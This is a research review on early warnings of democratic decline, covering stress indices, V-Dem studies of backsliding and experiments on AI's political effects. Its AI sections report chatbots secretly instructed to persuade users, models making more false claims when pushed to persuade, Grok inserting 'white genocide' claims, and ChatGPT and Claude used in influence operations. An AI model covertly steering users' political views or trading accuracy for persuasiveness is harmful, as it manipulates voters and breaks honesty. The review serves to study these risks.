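If α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. In a monthly poll of trust in government, the effect of a scandal would take one month to fade by half when α is 0.5 and more than six months when it is 0.9.

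The method, which looks for rising variance and autocorrelation before a sudden change, works in some physical systems. Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions*, found that rising variance in voltage was a consistently good warning of voltage collapse in small models of power grids. But in a test on cloud cover, *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) found that autocorrelation never trended upwards and variance did so for only one variable. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describes systems in which both measures fall before a change. *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) notes that random shocks can also push a system into a new state when it is not near a tipping point.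 In politics, a coup by a few officers might be such a shock.

There is little evidence from politics that recovery slows before a crisis. *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017) models a democracy in which public opinion changes faster than governments can respond, and predicts slower recovery near the point of instability, but this result is theoretical. *War* (2014) found acceleration rather than slowing down in the international system's record of wars. *Using Correlation Adaptometry Method in Assessing Societal Stress* (2012) applied a related idea to Ukrainian polls from 2009 to 2012, on the expectation that people's fears would become more correlated and more spread out after elections. The polls ended too early to show whether any such signal came before the revolution of February 2014.

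Lack of data is a serious obstacle. Analysts usually calculate α in a moving window, often a quarter as long as the series. With fifty years of annual democracy scores, each window has about 12 observations and the standard error of α is roughly 0.25, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Ten years of weekly polls would reduce the error to about 0.08, though a change in the pollster's sample size could still change the variance.

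### Which terms could information change?

Neither Turchin nor his critics have tested how information affects the index, but some effects can be inferred from the formula. Distrust of government is the only input that information could change directly. If news, propaganda or chatbot answers raised distrust from 60 to 72 percent, the index would rise by a fifth with the other inputs unchanged. But where 80 percent of people already distrust the government, further distrust can raise the index by at most a quarter. Distrust can also rise without manipulation, when people learn something true about a bad government.

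Information cannot directly change the number of people in their twenties, the share living in cities, the national debt, wages or the supply of government jobs. It could affect some of them indirectly, for example by helping to elect a government that borrows more. AI could also lower relative wages through automation, which would raise the index without any change in what people read or believe. Georgescu warns that disregarding AI's effect on future wages and inequality may harm the workers most affected.

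The formula also has no separate terms for radical ideologies or norms of cooperation among elites, although Turchin's wider theory includes both and information might change them. A campaign that made rival politicians more hostile to each other would not change the index unless it also affected one of the measured terms. Anyone monitoring AI's political effects would therefore learn more from frequent surveys of trust, reported separately, than from the combined index.

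## Which signs of democratic decline appear first, and how reliable are the measures?

If democratic institutions weaken in a regular order, the first to weaken could serve as early warning signs. Studies differ on whether legislatures and courts usually weaken before the media and civil society. They mostly agree that elections weaken last, so election fraud is usually a late warning sign.

### The order of institutional decline

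The most systematic evidence comes from V-Dem data. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) compares 31 indicators across all 69 completed episodes of backsliding that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. Seven of the indicators cover checks on the executive by legislatures, courts and oversight bodies, thirteen cover the media, civil society and free discussion, and eleven cover elections and parties.

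The researchers put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 4 and compared them in pairs. If voting rights stay at 4 while legislative oversight drops to 2, voting rights are the higher of the two. When one indicator is higher than another in more than half of the observed stages of decline, the researchers infer that it falls later. Each indicator then gets a score:

score = number of indicators usually above it − number usually below it

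A score near 30 means the indicator tends to fall early, and a score near −30 means it falls late. On average, checks on the executive fell first, followed by the media and civil society, then elections and parties. The researchers had expected the media and civil society to fall first. These did weaken earlier in countries with more democratic experience than in other countries, but since 1994 they have tended to weaken later than in previous decades.

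The method measures the order of declines only indirectly. Suppose a country scores 2 for legislative oversight and 3 for press freedom, and both fall by one point in the same year. Oversight is lower throughout, so the method counts it as having declined first. The researchers have to assume that a 2 for oversight is as bad as a 2 for press freedom, which is hard to check.

Sato and colleagues also compared the democracies that broke down with those that survived. The indicators declined in a very similar order in both groups, but three fell relatively early in the breakdowns: oversight of the executive by bodies such as an ombudsman, the legislature's willingness to investigate the government, and the independence of the body that runs elections. The researchers suggest these could be warning signs.

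This is weak evidence for a warning system. Of the 69 episodes, 62 ended in breakdown, so an analyst who predicted breakdown every time would have been right 90 percent of the time without looking at any indicator. Only seven democracies survived, so a different course of events in one or two of them could change which indicators stand out. A later version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), finds the same overall order in 63 episodes up to 2022, but the three main findings in its summary do not include the warning signs.

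### Why another study found no fixed order

Wunsch and Blanchard (2022), in *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, also used V-Dem data but concluded that backsliding follows "no universal template". They studied 79 countries that became democracies from 1974 onwards, including those that never declined. For each year, they categorised each country separately on elections, on the media and civil society, and on checks on the executive. They then measured how many changes would turn one country's history into another's, and grouped the countries with similar histories.

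This produced eight groups. Four of them, with 35 countries, were broadly stable, and the other four showed different kinds of backsliding. In Serbia, all three areas deteriorated at almost the same time from 2012. In the Czech Republic, the media and civil society weakened while courts and parliament remained strong. In one group of eight countries, almost all of the decline was in the media and civil society.

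Part of the disagreement comes from which countries each study includes. Sato and colleagues counted only completed declines of more than 0.1 on V-Dem's electoral index, and nearly all of these ended democracy in the country. A country that restricts its media and goes no further may be missing from their data but appears in Wunsch and Blanchard's. Sato and colleagues also calculated one average order of decline across all their episodes, which is possible even if few countries follow that order, while Wunsch and Blanchard looked for distinct types of decline.

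The definition of an episode may also affect the order in which signs appear. The electoral index covers elections, expression and association, but not checks by courts or the legislature. If a government weakens the courts first, the episode begins only when something in the electoral index starts to fall. By then the courts' scores are already low, and the method correctly counts this as an early decline. But it also counts courts that had always been weak as having declined early.

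Wunsch and Blanchard found no single sequence, but they found that governments attacked the media and civil society most often, and they recommend treating such attacks as an early warning. In a January 2025 policy brief for V-Dem, Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg wrote that the media and civil society are typically attacked first. But Lindberg also co-wrote the study that put checks on the executive first, so the order of the first two steps is unsettled even within V-Dem.

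The studies agree more about how serious each sign is. Wunsch and Blanchard found that checks on the executive were generally more resilient, but that their collapse more often accompanied a full reversal of democracy. The loss of independent oversight is therefore a stronger reason for alarm than an attack on the media, which is common and may lead no further.

Election scores look less useful as a warning. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg compared countries' V-Dem scores in 2013 with changes in their Freedom House category by 2024. Among countries rated "Partly Free", low election scores did not predict a downgrade, but low scores for civil society, the rule of law and open debate did. Among "Free" countries, low economic opportunity was the strongest predictor. But only 23 countries became less free over the period, and some of those with low scores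 may have started closer to the boundary between categories.

### Polarisation before the decline

*Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit, 2026) compares 50 episodes of backsliding led by elected governments with similar democracies that did not decline, because studying only countries that declined cannot show what protected the others. It makes 21 comparisons, each testing one feature of a country's politics.

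In one comparison, van Lit tests whether a legislature that investigates the government protects democracy. V-Dem dates the start of Hungary's decline to 2006, so he looked for another eastern European democracy that resembled Hungary as it was in 2004 and 2005 on three related measures: oversight by other bodies, questioning of officials, and the opposition's ability to scrutinise the government. The closest match was Albania in 2013 and 2014. He did not match the countries on legislative investigations. If investigations protect democracies, the countries that avoided decline should tend to score higher on them than the declining countries they were matched with.

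Van Lit then estimated each effect with a logistic regression, as Goldstone and colleagues had done for political instability. Only ideological polarisation had a consistent effect. V-Dem's experts rate how far differences of opinion on major political issues lead to serious clashes, and van Lit rescaled their ratings from 0 (most polarised) to 1 (least). Across six versions of the model, the coefficient for polarisation ranged from −16.9 to −21.8. At −16.9, a rise of 0.1 on this scale reduces the odds of decline by about 82 percent (e^(−1.69) ≈ 0.18). This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of about 20 percent to one of 96 percent.

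No single formal institution had a comparable effect, but courts and legislatures may still matter. The comparisons used between 28 and 48 matched episodes, and van Lit says the small samples probably explain most of the null results. The matches were worst for executive oversight, one of the three warning signs that Sato and colleagues identified. Only 13 of its 41 matches met van Lit's standard for similarity.

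The result for polarisation is also less secure than it looks. With 21 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one should appear significant by chance. Van Lit reports p-values of 0.02 and 0.03 for polarisation, but a strict correction for 21 tests would require about 0.002. The six versions of the model reuse the same matched countries, so their agreement does not independently confirm the result. Van Lit also matched countries only on related features, which for polarisation were support for democracy and hostility between political camps. The more polarised countries may therefore also have had weaker courts.

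Even so, the finding fits earlier evidence. The factionalism that made partial democracies so unstable in Goldstone and colleagues' model is also a form of polarisation. They used different data and a different measure, which makes it less likely that both results are luck. A change in political information could also plausibly affect polarisation, so any monitoring should include it. But a country can be polarised for decades without losing its democracy, and van Lit's results do not show how soon decline would follow a rise in polarisation.

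### How often do democracies survive?

Nord and Lindberg report that about 80 percent of the backsliding episodes that began in democracies since 1900 ended in breakdown. That figure, which makes any confirmed decline look like an emergency, depends on how researchers treat unfinished episodes. The brief covers 99 episodes up to 2023, of which 15 were still undecided. The table uses these counts to show the share that broke down under three assumptions about the undecided episodes.

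| Undecided episodes | Since 1900 | Since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 75 of 84 (89%) | 41 of 49 (84%) |
| All survive | 75 of 99 (76%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| All break down | 90 of 99 (91%) | 56 of 64 (88%) |

The definition of an episode matters more, because a democracy that loses 0.05 on the electoral index and then recovers isn't counted. Suppose that 100 democracies begin to decline and 60 of them stop before losing 0.1. If 32 of the remaining 40 break down, the reported rate is 80 percent, but the risk when the decline began was only 32 percent. Nobody knows how many small declines stopped early, because that depends on how small a change counts as a decline rather than noise in the ratings.

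For some countries, the definition of an episode overlaps with the definition of breakdown. V-Dem generally requires a score above 0.5 for a country to count as an electoral democracy, so a democracy that starts at 0.58 will fall below that line if it loses more than 0.1, the decline that counts as an episode. V-Dem's researchers record a breakdown only if the country also holds an election under the new regime or remains in the new category for some time. A democracy that starts at 0.85 can lose 0.3 and still survive. The 80 percent figure mixes these two situations, so it is a poor guide to the risk for any particular country.

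Panzano and Tomini (2026), in *Unity makes strength*, modified V-Dem's list to include cases that other studies considered important. They found 69 episodes between 2000 and 2023 alone, the same number that Sato and colleagues found for more than a century. They also point out that backsliding has recently spread without an equivalent rise in breakdowns.

A democracy's survival can be temporary too. In a brief published in January 2025, Nord and Lindberg used data up to 2023 and named the United States as a recent example of a democracy that had resisted breakdown. Trump began his second term that month, and V-Dem recorded a steep decline in American democracy during 2025.

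### Are the experts too pessimistic?

All of these studies depend at least partly on expert ratings. In 2024, the political scientists Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether the global decline of the previous decade also appears in facts that require little judgement. They found little sign of it:

- Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s.
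- Of 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to evade it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time.
- The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

An index combining many such measures, but not the figures for journalists, was almost at its highest level ever in 2020. When Little and Meng weighted countries by population, the index fell from about 2018, but this depended heavily on India and China. They accept that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, had become less democratic, but object to the claim of a worldwide decline.

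They offered two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have turned to subtler methods that objective measures miss, or experts may have become stricter, perhaps because the news was full of warnings about democracy. In the second case:

change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

V-Dem corrects for individual experts who are unusually harsh or lenient. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, a reply by Knutsen, Marquardt and other researchers who work on V-Dem, acknowledges that this correction would probably fail if all of a country's experts became stricter at once. But the researchers think such a shift is unlikely to explain much of the trend. The experts answer specific questions, such as how much violence accompanied an election, with a written description for each possible answer. Most are citizens or residents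 of the country they rate. The researchers also tested for growing pessimism among the experts and found no evidence of it.

Knutsen and colleagues also argue that Little and Meng were measuring something different. Elected leaders who want more power now tend to weaken courts, the media and civil society instead of stuffing ballot boxes, and objective election data will largely miss this. V-Dem's electoral index and Little and Meng's index had a correlation of only 0.16 among country-years that scored at least 0.4 on V-Dem's. The time period also matters. Knutsen and colleagues could hardly see a global trend from one year to the next, but they found clear declines in 32 countries and clear improvements in 11 between 2012 and 2022.

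Hungary illustrates the conceptual disagreement. Orbán's defeat in 2026 showed that its rulers could lose an election, so it did well by that test, though it had done badly for years by a test that includes the media and courts. Both results can be accurate, but an early-warning system needs the broader test, because Orbán's government had weakened those institutions long before it lost an election.

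Other researchers have taken positions between the two sides. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known democracy indices. It found backsliding, but later and milder than some of the original indices show. It also found that Freedom House's scores in particular did not follow the observable data. Writing as Freedom House's research director, Gorokhovskaia disputed the idea that alarm in the American media had biased its analysts in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024). Little and Meng then said in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had wanted to provoke a debate about measurement, not to settle what the global trend was.

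The two sides disagree less than the original exchange suggests. Both accept that some democracies have declined badly. Panzano and Tomini (2026) describe backsliding as the dominant trend but say it has mainly affected aspects of democracy other than elections, which is compatible with much of Little and Meng's evidence. The size of the global decline remains uncertain because no objective data cover everything the experts rate.

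This uncertainty is less of a problem for warnings about individual countries. If experts everywhere became stricter by the same amount, every country's score would fall, but the ranking would stay much the same. The change would matter most for countries near the boundary between democracy and autocracy, where slightly stricter standards can reclassify a democracy as an autocracy. It could also distort comparisons between years, such as van Lit's match of Hungary in 2004–2005 with Albania in 2013–2014.

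### How late the data arrive

Accurate ratings are of limited use if they arrive too late. According to Nord and Lindberg, countries that reversed a decline did so, on average, within about four to six years of its start, and almost none recovered their former level of democracy after more than a decade. Because V-Dem's annual scores can arrive more than a year after the events, a government or aid agency that waits for two consecutive falls before acting could lose two or three of those four to six years.

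Election indicators can be slower still. V-Dem asks its experts whether a particular national election was free and fair, so the answer can change only at the next election. If a country votes in November 2024 and next in November 2028, a government takeover of the election commission in February 2025 cannot lower the rating for election quality until the 2028 vote. On V-Dem's current timetable, the new score would appear in March 2029. Little and Meng's measure of whether ruling parties lose has the same problem, because it carries forward the last election's result for up to six years. This delay may be one reason why elections seem to decline last in the study by Sato and colleagues.

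V-Dem revises its data every year and backdates episodes, which makes it harder to tell whether an indicator would have worked as a warning. But V-Dem numbers its editions, so researchers could test a proposed warning sign fairly by using only the edition available at the time. Neither the study of institutional order nor van Lit's matching study did this, because both were designed to explain past declines rather than simulate a forecast.

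Records of individual events can fill some of the gap. The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset, which Panzano and Tomini used, records the months in which governments undermined democracy and those in which others resisted. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends event data for following what happens on the ground, but warns that it is hard to combine into scores that can be compared across countries. A country with more journalists may also appear to have more abuses.

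An agency could log specific acts as they happen, such as the dismissal of an ombudsman or a law that puts the election commission under a minister. Expert surveys every few months, like Bright Line Watch's, could show whether specialists consider those acts serious. V-Dem's annual scores would then help the agency check whether the country's decline was unusual by international standards.

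## What is AI known to do to political beliefs and elections?

In experiments, a short conversation with a chatbot changes people's political opinions more than advertisements usually do, and more than champion debaters can. The effect was about a tenth as large in an eight-week trial that imitated everyday use. Nobody has shown that AI decided a national election.

AI could also do harm in ways other than persuasion. Propagandists can use it to produce forged documents and false identities cheaply. People who ask a chatbot a question may get a wrong or slanted answer. Once voters know that software can fabricate a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake. The evidence on persuasion is by far the best, because researchers can randomly assign people to a conversation with an AI.

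### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments so far. It lists 76,977 British participants in three studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of people at a little over 42,000, so some probably took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and covered 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

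| Model | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 |

GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. Larger models were more persuasive, but the training that developers add after a model's initial training made more difference. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers estimated that training with a hundred times more computing power would add only 3.2 points.

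The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which had worried many people since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added only 0.4 points on average.

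Persuasive models are also cheap to make. The researchers had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A campaign could do the same without any large AI company's permission.

Gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81 percent were mostly accurate. But when they instructed the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

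The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Models probably make false claims because they run short of accurate ones when pushed to produce many.

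In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to a few rounds of conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran the experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Among about 2,300 Americans, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate. Americans may have been harder to move because most had spent years forming a view of Trump. The researchers also found large effects on people's views of a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic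 drugs, a subject on which fewer people had firm opinions.

As in the British experiments, the chatbots persuaded people mostly with facts and evidence. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warned that such inaccuracies can spread unevenly even when the models are explicitly told to be truthful.

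### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The figures below show how far each group moved opinions on British policy questions, relative to a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
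|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had weeks of notice, were paid for their research and competed for cash prizes. Their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage seems to come from the amount of text, and might not exist in a spoken conversation on a doorstep.

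Participants were poor at detecting inaccuracy, as their feeling that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The AI therefore influenced what participants did with their money as well as how they answered a questionnaire.

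Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third lasted more than a month. In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which could easily be zero. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 percent a month, only about 1 percent would have remained after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), but about 15 percent of the AI's effect did. Together, the studies suggest that most of the fading happens early and that a small part of the effect lasts.

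### Why voters may react differently

These participants were paid for their attention, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Chatbots could be less persuasive in everyday use, where a voter can close the chat and may soon hear the opposite argument from a friend. They could also be more persuasive, because people use them for months, come to trust them, and often let them remember earlier conversations.

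*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both possibilities. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

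The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. That is 0.49 points on the researchers' five-point scale, or about 12 percent of its range, which is similar to the British results. The service could therefore change minds when people discussed the policy.

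The average effect depends on how many people a message reaches and how far it moves them:

average effect = share reached × effect on those reached

The secret instruction raised the share of people who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on those reached was only 0.068, compared with 0.36 in the open conversation. An effect of 0.36 on those reached would have produced an average effect of about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). The chatbot's remarks about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and passing remarks seem to be a weak form of argument.

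The alteration was also hard to keep secret, because participants with the altered chatbot were somewhat more likely to think that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would have more influence but also a greater risk of exposure.

Velez and colleagues chose their topic because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, so a secret campaign about a well-known candidate might do even less. But they altered only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be persuasive, which made a large difference in the British experiments. The trial is also weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot directly how they should vote, since they start the political conversation themselves.

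### How many people ask

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September, about five weeks before the midterm elections. It found that 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, 12 percent to find out how to vote, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. Because these figures include people who only planned to use AI, they probably overstate actual use.

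Company data seem to show much less interest. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which elections and voting made up about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01 percent. But the share of people who ask about an election can be much larger than the share of conversations about it. If every user had 200 conversations in the months before an election and asked about the candidates in one of them, those conversations would make up only 0.5 percent of the total. On Velez and colleagues' own service, about 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterms. That averages 0.56 conversations for a participant who had the required ten a week for eight weeks, so a large minority of participants could have discussed the election once.

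Suppose that 10 percent of voters ask a chatbot whom to support, that every chatbot favours the same candidate, and that each conversation has the effect that the pro-Harris chatbot had on likely Trump voters. By a rough calculation, the average preference would shift by about 0.4 points out of 100, and a little over 0.1 points would remain after a month. With the effects found in Canada and Poland, the shift would be 1 point at first and about 0.3 after a month. These are changes in how warmly people rate a candidate, and fewer people would change their vote. If chatbots favoured different candidates, some of the effects would cancel out. The estimates could be too low for an obscure referendum, where opinions are weaker and a chatbot may be a voter's main source.

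### Corrected beliefs and political knowledge

AI's ability to change minds with facts can also make people better informed. In the best-known experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Roughly a quarter of participants no longer leaned towards believing their theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

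Later work supports the result. Velez and colleagues cite a running review of randomised trials that found an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That is somewhat larger than the effect of their own open conversation about basic income.

AI also seems to be a reasonable way to learn about ordinary political questions. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) randomly assigned about 2,900 people in Britain to research political questions with a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount.

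These benefits depend as much as the harms do on how many people AI reaches. Researchers paid the conspiracy believers to discuss their theory, and a convinced believer has little reason to start such a conversation at home. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford accepts that campaigns may compete to find, distort or invent useful facts, but doubts that facts will lose all their value. Whether AI does more good or harm will depend largely on what instructions companies and campaigns give their models.

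### Deception at scale

Language models also make it easier to run a false organisation, because one person can use them to write fluently in several languages and under several names. In October 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts behind two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes both in detail.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Those employees seem to have written much of what the institute published themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and to write scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some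 of their work seemed to target politics in Argentina and Bolivia. At least some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to real publications, using ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. This part of the campaign relied on human editors and was more successful than the social media comments the operators generated in bulk, which attracted few likes or replies.

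OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. For example, Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the Russian operatives used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, describes Iranian state propagandists using Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. She argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion remains in question.

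These cases are a biased sample. A company can see what people do with its own chatbot, but it cannot see an operator who runs an open model on a private computer, so careful operators will prefer open models. The known campaigns may therefore be the clumsier ones. The cases are also much better evidence of activity and audience size than of influence. For example, an official denial proves that a rumour spread, but doesn't show how many people believed it.

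### Wrong and slanted answers

A mistake in a popular chatbot can reach people of every political view who ask the same question, not just the readers of one newspaper. In 2025, journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news, in a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20 percent. Models have improved since, but in an October 2026 test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, about one in seven answers on voting logistics were still wrong or outdated.

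Chatbots can be politically slanted without anyone intending it. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles that matched the positions of different parties and asked which party to choose. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. Both parties then lost seats. That result gives no sign that the chatbots had a large influence, but it can't rule out some influence, because many other things affect an election.

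A slant in a chatbot's answers can also be deliberate, or at least come from a single change. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. The claims were so out of place that users noticed immediately. A subtler slant would be harder to notice in any one conversation, but outsiders could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly.

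Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested whether people absorb such a slant. They gave about 300 Americans a chatbot to help with political questions and a budgeting exercise, without telling them that some versions favoured one side. People moved towards the chatbot's side even when that side opposed their own party. This result looks more worrying than Velez and colleagues', but participants had to consult the chatbot about the issues on which it was slanted. Both experiments indicate that the danger is greatest when people bring political questions to a chatbot themselves.

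### Doubt about true evidence

In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris in Detroit was AI-generated. Researchers call the benefit a politician may gain from such a claim the "liar's dividend".

In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants learned about a real scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story this way. The statement raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly didn't when they had seen it on video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may offer less protection against false denials now.

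An earlier British experiment suggests that fabricated videos may also reduce trust in news. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people versions of a fabricated video of Barack Obama. Few believed its false statement, but it left many unsure, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon thinks that AI is unlikely to change election results much soon, and worries more about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. Distrust of government is also the only input to Turchin's stress index that information could change directly. But trust in government and the press was falling in many countries long before language models existed, and no study has yet measured how much of the recent decline is due to AI.

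### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the one people most often cite as corrupted by AI. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

The main public evidence came from intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified that week. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who paid roughly $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. They also recorded more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The agencies pointed to a state actor and noted similarities to Russian methods, but the documents did not prove who had directed the campaign. However,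 the Romanian outlet Snoop later reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

In its ruling, the court said the campaign had involved the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", along with undeclared funding. But the published evidence is mostly about accounts, payments and TikTok's failure to label political content, and does not show that any AI-generated forgery changed many votes. TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI, and by that broader definition AI was central to Georgescu's rise. The case is much weaker evidence about chatbots and synthetic media.

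Nobody has established how many votes the campaign won either. Many Romanians were angry about prices and corruption, and some would have voted for an outsider anyway. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that a court should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone. Romania held the election again in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred, and the centrist Nicușor Dan won. Responding to the campaign meant cancelling a national vote and removing the leading candidate, so a mistaken judgement about manipulation could itself seriously damage a democracy.

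### Fakes in later elections

There were clearer examples of AI forgeries in elections in 2025 and 2026, but none clearly changed a result. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fabricated news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn. She won with 63 percent of the vote. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's political director shared an AI-generated video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, appeared to promise pension cuts. Magyar won the April 2026 election.

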